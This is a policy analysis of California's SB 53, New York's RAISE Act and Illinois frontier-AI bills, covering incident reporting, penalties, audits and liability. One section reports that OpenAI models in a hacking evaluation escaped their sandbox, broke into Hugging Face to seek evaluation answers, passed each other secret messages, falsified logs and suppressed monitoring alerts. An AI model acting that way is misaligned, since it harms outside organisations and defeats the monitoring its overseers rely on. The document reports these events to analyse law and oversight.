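Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. A smaller developer need only give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, while a large one must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as a release, so a developer can send an unreleased model to outside testers without first publishing a report. This avoids the "catch-22" that Anthropic saw in SB 1047.

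Other information goes only to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send the office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too, but they cannot obtain developers' reports under California's public records law.

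The act also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. It protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or their managers. Unlike SB 1047, it does not protect contractors, such as hired red-teamers.

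### The penalty and private claims

Under SB 53, a large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on the violation's severity. The penalty applies if the developer fails to publish or send a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a statement the law prohibits, or violates its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. A frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must also report critical incidents, but the penalty section does not apply to a developer of that size.

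For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The total penalty depends largely on how a court counts violations, which the act does not define. If a developer ignores a promised safeguard for 30 days, a court could find one violation or 30.

The patient in the hospital example could not sue under the disclosure rules and would receive no share of a penalty. She would keep her ordinary claims, because the act preserves existing rights and remedies. The act might also help her prove negligence. If the developer's framework promised to suspend accounts that showed signs of hacking, and the developer left the attacker's account open, a jury could treat the broken promise as evidence of carelessness. It is less certain that a violation of the act would itself prove negligence, since the legislature said it intended "to create more transparency",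 though the same passage says that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care".

Whistleblowers can sue the developer for retaliation and recover their legal fees if they win. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to her punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report.

### Catastrophic risk and the cyberattack clause

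The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
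- evade the control of its developer or user.

The second item leaves out much of what worried people about AI and hacking. SB 1047 covered a model that gave a human attacker precise instructions. Under SB 53, an attacker who directs a model step by step through a hospital's network is supervising it, so the item probably would not apply even if 60 patients died. It probably would apply if the attacker told an agent to attack hospitals and left it running for a week. Courts would have to decide the cases in between, because the act does not define "meaningful" supervision.

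The legislature chose this wording late. In July 2025 the bill still covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", according to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). The final text dropped assistance with cyberattacks but kept assistance with weapons. It also left "cyberattack" undefined, which matters for authorized testing.

Like SB 1047, SB 53 excludes risks from information that is available elsewhere, but it does not require that an ordinary person be able to get that information. An attack technique from an obscure conference talk would therefore be excluded if the model's version was substantially similar. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

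New York and Illinois later passed laws on the same model. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so any gap in California's definition also exists in the other two.

### From the veto to the signature

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) recommended principles based on "trust but verify". The group pointed to tobacco companies, which had concealed what they knew about cancer, as a reason to make AI developers disclose their own findings.

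SB 53, Wiener's new bill, did not let the state recover damages. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed strengthening it with independent audits from 2030. By September the bill was weaker, and the committee said the changes were meant "to address opposition concerns".

| Subject | Before the cuts | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
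| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on a state agency's advice |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Employees only |
| Assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries |

One change went the other way, lowering the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50.

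The committee did not attribute individual cuts to particular groups. It listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless it was amended, though the committee warned that some groups might not have had time to react to the latest changes. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The governor also influenced the bill. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Wiener said he had worked "very hard with the governor" on a bill that Newsom would sign.

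The cuts suggest that the trade groups disliked outside audits and open-ended power for the attorney general. Some companies also objected to state rules in general. OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August 2025 about the cost of fragmented regulation. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) notes that the letter did not name SB 53, so it is wrong to say that OpenAI formally opposed the bill.

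Anthropic supported SB 53, which came close to what it had favored in 2024, a law that required honest disclosure but did not prescribe methods. The act probably also placed little new burden on Anthropic. The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, so the act mainly made that practice compulsory and extended it to any competitor that had not adopted it.

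The Senate approved the final text 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he called it a blueprint for other states. But *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group ARI, quotes him as saying the bill "does a little, not enough."

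### The first year in force

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a long study published by the Carnegie Endowment in November 2026, examines how to put the act into practice. Ziosi and colleagues observe that risks that were hypothetical when the act passed had been documented within a year, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into other organizations' databases. They defend the act as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but write that California still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and needs more capacity to evaluate models. They treat basic questions, such as how detailed a framework should be, as open.

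People close to the policy wrote the study. One writer, Cuéllar, helped lead Newsom's expert group and has since joined Anthropic. Another now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Their criticisms are more telling because they want the approach to succeed.

There is little official evidence on compliance so far. The emergency office's first summary of incidents and the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027. In February, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was building an AI accountability program, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", as Mission Local reported.

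### Whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face intrusion

The act's first serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and the models were in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. They escaped through a previously unknown flaw in the service that supplied them with software packages, then broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company, to look for the answers to the evaluation. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026).

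On August 10, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told legislators that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That conclusion is easy to understand under the act's first three categories, but harder to understand under the fourth.

| Critical safety incident | July 2025 version | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals model weights | Always | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
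| A catastrophic risk causes harm | Yes | Yes |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this | Always | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

Nobody reported a death or injury, and the damage seems to have been far below $1 billion, so deception is the only remaining ground for requiring disclosure. The act excludes only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. KQED therefore overstated the exclusion when it reported that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

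Arnold and Llerena reached a similar conclusion in July. They thought the models had arguably used deception, though nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions. More evidence came in late August, when the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, as Mission Local reported. Snow had already given the state's answer. The office later said only that the act was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

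The remaining condition, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena doubted that a break-in with limited losses and no injuries showed such an increase. It is also reasonable to argue that it did, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction, which is the conduct that the act's definition describes, and the same ability could kill people if used against a hospital network. No court has decided the point, so the state's reading is plausible but not settled.

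The July 2025 version of the bill would probably have required a report, because it covered deception without the extra condition. The amendments that satisfied the bill's opponents added that condition. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would also have covered the intrusion.

### Investigations and California's lawsuit

Even if OpenAI did not have to report the intrusion, the attorney general could seek penalties if the company had broken its own framework or misled the public about its safeguards. Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena around the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) had announced a subpoena in August, although Alabama had no comparable statute on frontier AI.

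On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He claims the company created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community, and violated California's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Press accounts of the complaint do not mention a claim for civil penalties under SB 53.

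The older law offers smaller penalties. Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), so he would have to prove 400 violations to match a single maximum penalty under SB 53. But he also wants a court to make OpenAI monitor its models, secure its testing environments, and give up profits from the practices he objects to. SB 53's penalty section provides for none of this, so a state that wants to change how a developer runs its tests has a good reason to rely on general law.

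### Whether the law penalizes the right thing

ARI mainly criticizes SB 53 for holding companies to their own commitments without giving the state a systematic way to check them. The attorney general has to depend on whistleblowers, news reports and his own suspicions. Bonta's subpoena followed a public scandal rather than a routine check. The act's text supports ARI's criticism, since it requires no audits and gives the emergency office no power to inspect a developer. Ziosi and colleagues nevertheless describe the act as empowering government to verify what companies claim.

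The act can also penalize a developer for promising too much. A company that promises to monitor every hacking test around the clock and misses a night has clearly broken its framework, while one that promises to monitor tests "as appropriate" and watches none of them may not have. Companies can also weaken their promises later if they publish the change and a reason for it. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned commitments to pause development near certain danger thresholds. Nothing suggests that SB 53 caused these changes, but it did not prevent them.

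Defenders reply that legislators do not yet know enough to write good safety rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly prefers rules based on demonstrated risks. On this view, disclosure gives legislators and courts the facts they will need later.

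In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company's safety promises deceptive and cites OpenAI's own report that its agents had suppressed monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Published promises can clearly help a plaintiff, and SB 53 ensures that every large developer makes some. The Hugging Face hack also changed the debate about future rules. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI itself asked the state in August to amend SB 53 to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation.

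The public learned about the intrusion because Hugging Face detected it and OpenAI chose to describe it, not because of SB 53. OpenAI also limited the outside investigation. Mission Local reported that the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. A less cooperative company could have disclosed none of this.

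Disclosure is well justified, but the act requires too little of it. Arnold and Llerena point out that a developer may have to investigate an incident to learn whether it meets the act's conditions, although reports are meant to prompt investigations. A mandatory report need only give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. They recommend requiring reports of stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody has been hurt, and giving the state power to demand the details.

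## New York's RAISE Act and the rules dropped before it took effect

In June 2025, three months before California enacted SB 53, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The bill, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the condition that legislators rewrite it. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, mostly follows California's and omits the prohibition.

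### The bill the legislature passed

The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation (training a small model on the output of a large one) if the computing cost exceeded $5 million. The duties applied to "large developers", those that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

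Before releasing a model, a large developer would have had to publish a safety and security protocol, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and put "appropriate safeguards" in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have released the model or used it in its own business.

The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The cause had to be a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that acted "with no meaningful human intervention" and did something that would be a crime of intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. The bill did not mention cyberattacks, but an autonomous break-in to a computer could have qualified as such a crime. The crime requirement would have helped security testers, because breaking into a computer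 is generally a crime only without the owner's permission. The final law mentions cyberattacks but, like California's, does not define the term.

The attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, as well as a court order. Unlike SB 1047, which allowed penalties only after harm or an imminent threat, the RAISE Act would have let New York sue over a careless release that hurt nobody. But the state could not have recovered damages under the bill, and injured people could not have sued under it.

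The bill defined neither "unreasonable risk" nor "appropriate safeguards", and it lacked SB 1047's list of factors for judging reasonable care. Until a court interpreted those terms, a developer deciding whether to release a model would have had little guidance. The Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. That overstates the power, since the attorney general would have had to persuade a court.

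### The test for harm through a human wrongdoer

When a person misuses a model, as the attacker did in the hospital example, someone has to decide whether the developer shares responsibility. The passed bill attributed the harm to the developer only under three conditions:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing about the harm;
- the wrongdoer's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities;
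- a different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it.

Suppose a terrorist group kills 200 people with a chemical weapon after consulting a model. The developer's release of the model was probably a substantial factor if the model solved a problem that had defeated the group, but probably not if the group already knew how to make the weapon and the model only organized its notes. A filter that rival developers already used would be good evidence that the developer could have prevented the misuse.

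The second condition would have been the hardest for the state to meet. In an ordinary negligence case, a plaintiff usually needs to show only that the misuse was foreseeable, but the bill required it to be foreseeable as a *probable* consequence. A developer could have argued that mass murder is never a probable consequence of releasing a model that millions of people use harmlessly.

An earlier New York State Senate version set a test that would have been much easier for the state to meet. It attributed harm to a developer whose activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely". The Senate adopted the version with the stricter test on June 9, three days before the final votes, according to Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025). That version also dropped a requirement for yearly independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, including contractors who assessed a model's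 risks.

The test would have mattered less for hacking than for weapons. As with SB 53, an attack that a person directed step by step probably would not have met the definition, so the test could have applied only to attacks by autonomous agents.

The amendments removed the test, and the final law requires only that a model "materially contribute" to the harm. Both versions let a developer argue that somebody else was responsible, but neither explains when that argument should succeed. Removing the test has little effect on developers, because the final law penalizes them for failing to disclose information or keep their commitments, not for causing a catastrophe. In a private lawsuit, ordinary tort law on intervening causes still applies.

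### How the governor changed the bill

The Senate passed the bill almost unanimously on June 12, Andrews reported in *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. Gounardes said in a statement published by the New York State Senate that he wanted the largest companies to have a safety plan so that nobody could use their products to hurt people. He compared this to the safeguards people would expect from any company working on a potentially dangerous product.

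Opponents complained that the legislature had rushed the bill and that it would burden startups. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, an online commentary, replied that the bill had been public for months and that none of the 9,000 startups in question would have had to do anything. The bill's $100 million thresholds support the point about startups. In October 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* compared the unsigned bill with California's SB 53 and noted that Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 over concerns that it was too broad.

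When Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, she similarly objected in her memorandum to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed because legislators had agreed to change the act through a second bill, called a chapter amendment.

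According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the agreement included a new office to receive incident reports. It also let a developer explain in its report that it had limited knowledge of the incident if outsiders had modified the model. This would have helped companies that publish their models' weights. The text that Gounardes introduced in January in the New York State Senate (2026) has no such provision for modified models, but it lets any developer amend a report after learning more.

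The legislature passed the amendment on March 11, 2026, and Hochul signed it on March 27, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Alston & Bird had given March 19 as the original law's effective date, so the ban on dangerous releases was technically in force for eight days. It probably had little practical effect, since both houses had already voted to replace it.

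| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | Not prohibited |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate safeguards" | Those in the developer's own framework |
| Harm threshold | At least 100 people or $1 billion | More than 50 people or $1 billion |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
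| Court order as a remedy under the act | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours; urgent dangers to an appropriate authority within 24 |
| Who receives the reports | Attorney general and the state homeland security division | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who sues for these penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The final law keeps the 72-hour deadline but requires developers to report fewer incidents. Under the passed bill, a developer whose model weights were stolen would have had to report the theft if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm. The final law uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the developer has to report the theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, which makes the deadline of limited use as an early warning.

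Commentators disagree about how closely New York now matches California. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the act harmonizes with existing rules and does not add to a patchwork, while Mondaq's article calls it another unique state standard. The answer depends on which provisions one compares. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* found that the two states require identical frameworks and transparency reports, so developers don't have to write two of each. But New York also has a shorter deadline, mandatory registration, and an office that can add reporting rules without new legislation.

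### The exemption for universities

Under the passed bill, accredited colleges and universities did not count as large developers when they were doing academic research. The final law exempts their academic research on AI models from the whole act, but only if the institutions are in New York State. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing power for research in the state.

The exemption matters only to a university that trains a frontier model. Without it, the university would have to publish a transparency report and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If its revenue exceeded $500 million, which is easily possible for a large university, it would also have to publish a safety framework, send the state risk summaries, register, and help pay for the new office.

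The exemption does not help a professor who tests someone else's model. She would have no duties under the act even without it, and it does not protect her from account suspensions or computer-crime law.

Independent researchers fall outside the exemption because it depends on the institution's accreditation, not on the research. This does not affect a freelance tester, who has no developer duties. But a nonprofit laboratory that trained a frontier model for research would have to comply with the act, while a New York university doing the same work would not.

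Disclose.io, a group that encourages organizations to publish policies for receiving reports of security flaws, examined the exemption in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). It found that the RAISE Act has no safe harbor for good-faith security research. It also found that state bills and federal guidance tend to favor researchers with institutional backing, though it acknowledged that none of the bills decides who gets access to a model. The concern is reasonable because a developer can verify a university more easily than an independent researcher, but an exemption from developers' duties is weak evidence for it.

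The act's definition of deployment helps outside testers more. As in California, a developer can let them evaluate an unreleased model without first publishing a transparency report.

### What applies from January 1, 2027

As in California, every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report for a new model and report critical safety incidents. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that these two duties extend to smaller developers, although some news reports describe the whole act as applying only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The main penalties apply only to large developers.

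New York's law also places the same duties on large developers as SB 53 does for safety frameworks and the internal use of models, but it does not include California's whistleblower protections.

The 72 hours begin when a developer determines that a critical incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot extend the deadline by delaying a formal finding. California allows 15 days. New York kept California's separate 24-hour warning for imminent dangers, and Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) notes that this warning does not replace the report to the state.

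The new office is called DIGIT, short for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. Hochul announced its first full-time hire on September 21 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). She also said the state might require a "kill switch" for AI models. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

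A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of DIGIT's costs. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how enforcement against unregistered companies would work. The act sets a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. A full year of penalties would total $365,000, a small sum for a company with $500 million in revenue, though the state can also seek other penalties.

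The Paypers reports that a new research center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' frameworks. This could give New York more technical expertise than California has under SB 53. But the act does not require developers to give the center access to their models, and it does not set a minimum standard for the frameworks.

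### The pending bills on verifiers and minimum standards

On May 15, 2026, seven weeks after Hochul signed the amendment, Gounardes introduced two bills that would restore some of the rules dropped from the act.

S 10373, a 2026 New York State Senate bill, would require every large developer to hire an outside verifier each year. The verifier would check whether the developer had followed its framework, whether its redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements about catastrophic risk matched the evidence. It would see unredacted documents and any other materials reasonably necessary. The developer could not make the verifier's payment depend on the findings, and neither could have a financial stake in the other.

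The verifier would publish a summary of its report within 60 days, and DIGIT and the attorney general could inspect the full version. Until 2029, developers could choose any verifier that met the rules on conflicts of interest. After that, they could hire only verifiers accredited by DIGIT, which would judge the verifiers' expertise in corporate compliance and model safety. A small group of independent researchers might qualify, but the bill would not give researchers outside this system access to a model.

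An audit of this kind has limited value if the framework promises very little. S 10373 would partly address this by having the verifier identify passages that need more detail. S 10456, also before the New York State Senate (2026), would address it directly by requiring DIGIT to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 1, 2028, "in order to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". This would bring back the idea of unreasonable risk, but the regulator would have to specify in advance what developers must do about it. That would address Hochul's complaint about specificity better than removing the duty.

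DIGIT would have to consult academics, the Empire AI research institute, the attorney general, members of civil society, and AI developers. Disclose.io asked legislators to make sure the consultation included independent researchers. Its article quotes the bill as listing "academia, researchers", but the bill does not list researchers separately. Researchers without a university post would probably have to take part as members of civil society.

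Neither bill has advanced beyond the Senate's technology committee. Gounardes introduced them less than a month before the legislature adjourned, which MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) dates to the first week of June. A matching version of S 10373 appeared in the Assembly on July 29 (New York State Assembly, 2026). Unless the legislature passes the bills before its two-year session closes at the end of 2026, the sponsors will have to reintroduce them just as the RAISE Act takes effect.

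## Illinois's failed liability shield and its audit law

In spring 2026, Illinois senators were considering two opposing bills on AI catastrophes. SB 3444, which OpenAI supported, would have shielded frontier developers from most lawsuits over such events. SB 3261, which Anthropic supported, would have banned dangerous releases and required yearly audits. In late May, the legislature instead passed a third bill, SB 315, with both companies' support. It made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, but it contains neither the shield nor the ban.

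### The harms that SB 3444 covered

Illinois State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or at a computing cost above $100 million, with no revenue threshold. California's SB 1047 had required models to exceed both the computing and cost thresholds. The broader definition in SB 3444 would have let more companies claim protection from liability, rather than putting duties on more companies as it would have in California.

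The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to either involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or result from a model acting "with no meaningful human intervention" and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. These two categories closely follow the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it. The Illinois bill would have shielded developers from liability for much the same harms that the New York bill required them to prevent.

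These two categories made the shield narrower than some press accounts suggested. Munis, for example, described it as covering any case with 100 deaths or serious injuries. In the hospital example, the attacker directed the model himself, so even 100 injured patients could have sued the developer for negligence. The shield would have applied if he had told an AI agent to attack hospitals and left it to work alone. It would also have applied if a terrorist group had used a model's advice to make a chemical weapon, because the weapons category did not require the model to act by itself.

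### How a developer would have earned the shield

A developer qualified only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to publish a safety and security protocol and follow it before releasing the model. At release, it had to publish a transparency report summarizing its test results and what it had done about the risks it found.

These conditions were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of seven subjects, including the developer's tests, its danger thresholds and its protection of unreleased model weights. For each threshold, it needed only an "illustrative summary" of what the developer might do. The bill set no minimum standard for any of this, and the developer could redact "proprietary information".

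The developer also had to follow its protocol only "prior to the release". If a developer had promised in its protocol to watch for agents attacking hospitals, then carelessly missed a week of alerts after the release, it would have kept the shield unless the victims could show that the lapse was reckless.

The bill waived both conditions for a new model if the developer did not reasonably foresee a material difference in capabilities or risk from a model it had already evaluated in a similar way. A company releasing a series of small upgrades might therefore have kept its protection without publishing anything about the later ones.

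A developer with a similar protocol could also have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 (codes of practice) of the European Union's AI Act. It could instead have signed an agreement giving a US federal agency access to its models for research and testing, such as an assessment of cyber and biological risks. The agreement had to let the government release information about its evaluations of public models, and the developer had to certify to the Illinois attorney general that the agreement existed.

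Neither route required anyone to conclude that the model was safe. The European route required the developer only to agree to the requirements, not to meet them. Even if a federal agency had tested a model and published serious problems it found, the developer would still have satisfied this part of the bill. Releasing the model after such findings might have been reckless, but the victims would have had to prove that.

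Another clause treated compliance with a similar safety framework in a different state as compliance with the Illinois act. A developer that already followed California's SB 53 could have argued that it qualified for the liability shield without doing anything new.

### The difference between 99 injuries and 100

The bill provided that a qualifying developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms". Because it did not limit this protection to particular kinds of claims, it would have barred both negligence and strict liability claims, leaving victims to prove intent or recklessness. Recklessness usually means that someone knew about a serious risk and disregarded it, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. This standard also gives developers an incentive to investigate less, because they are harder to hold liable for risks they don't know about. The required protocol would have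 reduced this problem only slightly, since the developer chose its own tests.

The sharp threshold made the results stranger. For example, a developer might carelessly leave out a safeguard, and an AI agent acting on its own might then disable equipment in several hospitals. Each seriously injured patient loses $2 million, and the property damage is small.

| Patients seriously injured | Negligence claims without the shield | Negligence claims with the shield |
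|---|---|---|
| 99 | $198 million | $198 million |
| 100 | $200 million | None |
| 1,000 | $2 billion | None |

A 100th injury would have eliminated every claim, including those of the first 99 patients. In court, the developer would have wanted to prove that its model had injured at least 100 people, and the victims' lawyers would have had to dispute that. The bill also did not specify whether injuries from separate incidents counted together, whereas SB 53 requires a single incident.

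SB 3444 offered victims nothing in place of the claims it removed, such as a compensation fund or compulsory insurance. One can reasonably argue for special rules on disasters large enough to bankrupt a developer, since further liability would not make it more careful, but the largest developers could easily pay $200 million. Ball's 2025 proposal for a shield required developers to be certified by an outside body, whereas SB 3444 let a developer qualify by publishing its own documents.

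The shield would have done little for security professionals, because developers would still have faced claims over attacks that caused less than the threshold damage. Those claims are the most likely to make developers refuse requests for attack code. Under the crime requirement, the developer of an agent that caused $1 billion in damage would have been shielded if a criminal had launched it, but probably not if it had gone wrong during an authorized penetration test, which is not normally a crime.

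### The arguments over SB 3444

OpenAI's spokespeople defended the bill in April as a way to reduce serious risks while getting the technology to people and businesses, according to Munis. They pointed to the company's work with California and New York on safety frameworks and penalties, and said they hoped state laws would inform a national one.

The bill's European and federal routes fit that position. OpenAI had written to Governor Newsom on the subject in August 2025, in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). A developer that tests its models under one set of rules understandably wants to avoid repeating the work for each state. Other companies shared this interest. At a Senate hearing on April 9, Jarrett Catlin of the trade group TechNet warned that separate state laws were hard on smaller companies and that Illinois could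 become a "compliance outlier" (Cutinello, 2026, *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI*).

But a law can recognize outside safety rules without granting immunity from lawsuits, and critics focused on the immunity. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state policy for Anthropic, told Munis that transparency legislation should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability." The shield still allowed claims for intentional, reckless or smaller harms, but he was right that developers would have received a great deal in return for documents that many of them already published.

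Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, objected that the law usually disregards a defendant's state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous. She was comparing the bill with strict liability, which courts may never apply to frontier AI. Negligence is the more realistic comparison, and SB 3444 would have protected developers from negligence claims too. Gabriel Weil, who favors strict liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because it required so little of developers in return for near-total protection from the most extreme claims.

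Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that opposed the shield, claimed that 90 percent of people in Illinois were against it. He told Wired that the group had asked residents whether AI companies should be exempt from liability, as quoted in *It's just a bill*, a roundup on the political blog Capitol Fax (Miller, 2026). The figure suggests that a liability exemption is unpopular, but it comes from a campaigner's own poll, and Wisor gave neither the sample size nor the exact wording. As he described it, the question also left out the bill's conditions, and respondents might have answered differently if told about the safety protocol or the threshold of 100 injuries.

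### Anthropic's preferred bill

Illinois State Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat, sponsored SB 3261, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which contained much of what New York had dropped from the RAISE Act. The bill would have barred large developers from using or releasing a frontier model if doing so posed an unreasonable catastrophic risk, and required "appropriate safeguards" before release. A developer's published safety plan would also have had to be good enough to prevent unreasonable risk if followed.

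The bill also required more incident reports than SB 53 does. A developer would have had to report any theft or accidental release of a frontier model's weights, or a loss of control that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was hurt.

The child-safety rules would have applied to chatbots that minors were likely to use, if the chatbot had at least a million monthly users and its provider had at least $25 million in annual revenue. Providers would have had to publish a plan for protecting children, assess the risks before putting a new model into the chatbot, and report a child's death or bodily injury to the attorney general within 15 days.

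SB 3261 provided for the attorney general to sue chatbot providers for civil penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. A provider committed a violation by breaking one of the bill's duties, for example by failing to report a child's injury or misleading the public about the risks. Harming a child was not in itself a violation, and no clause gave an injured child or her parents a claim. The bill's text therefore does not support Munis's report that it would hold developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

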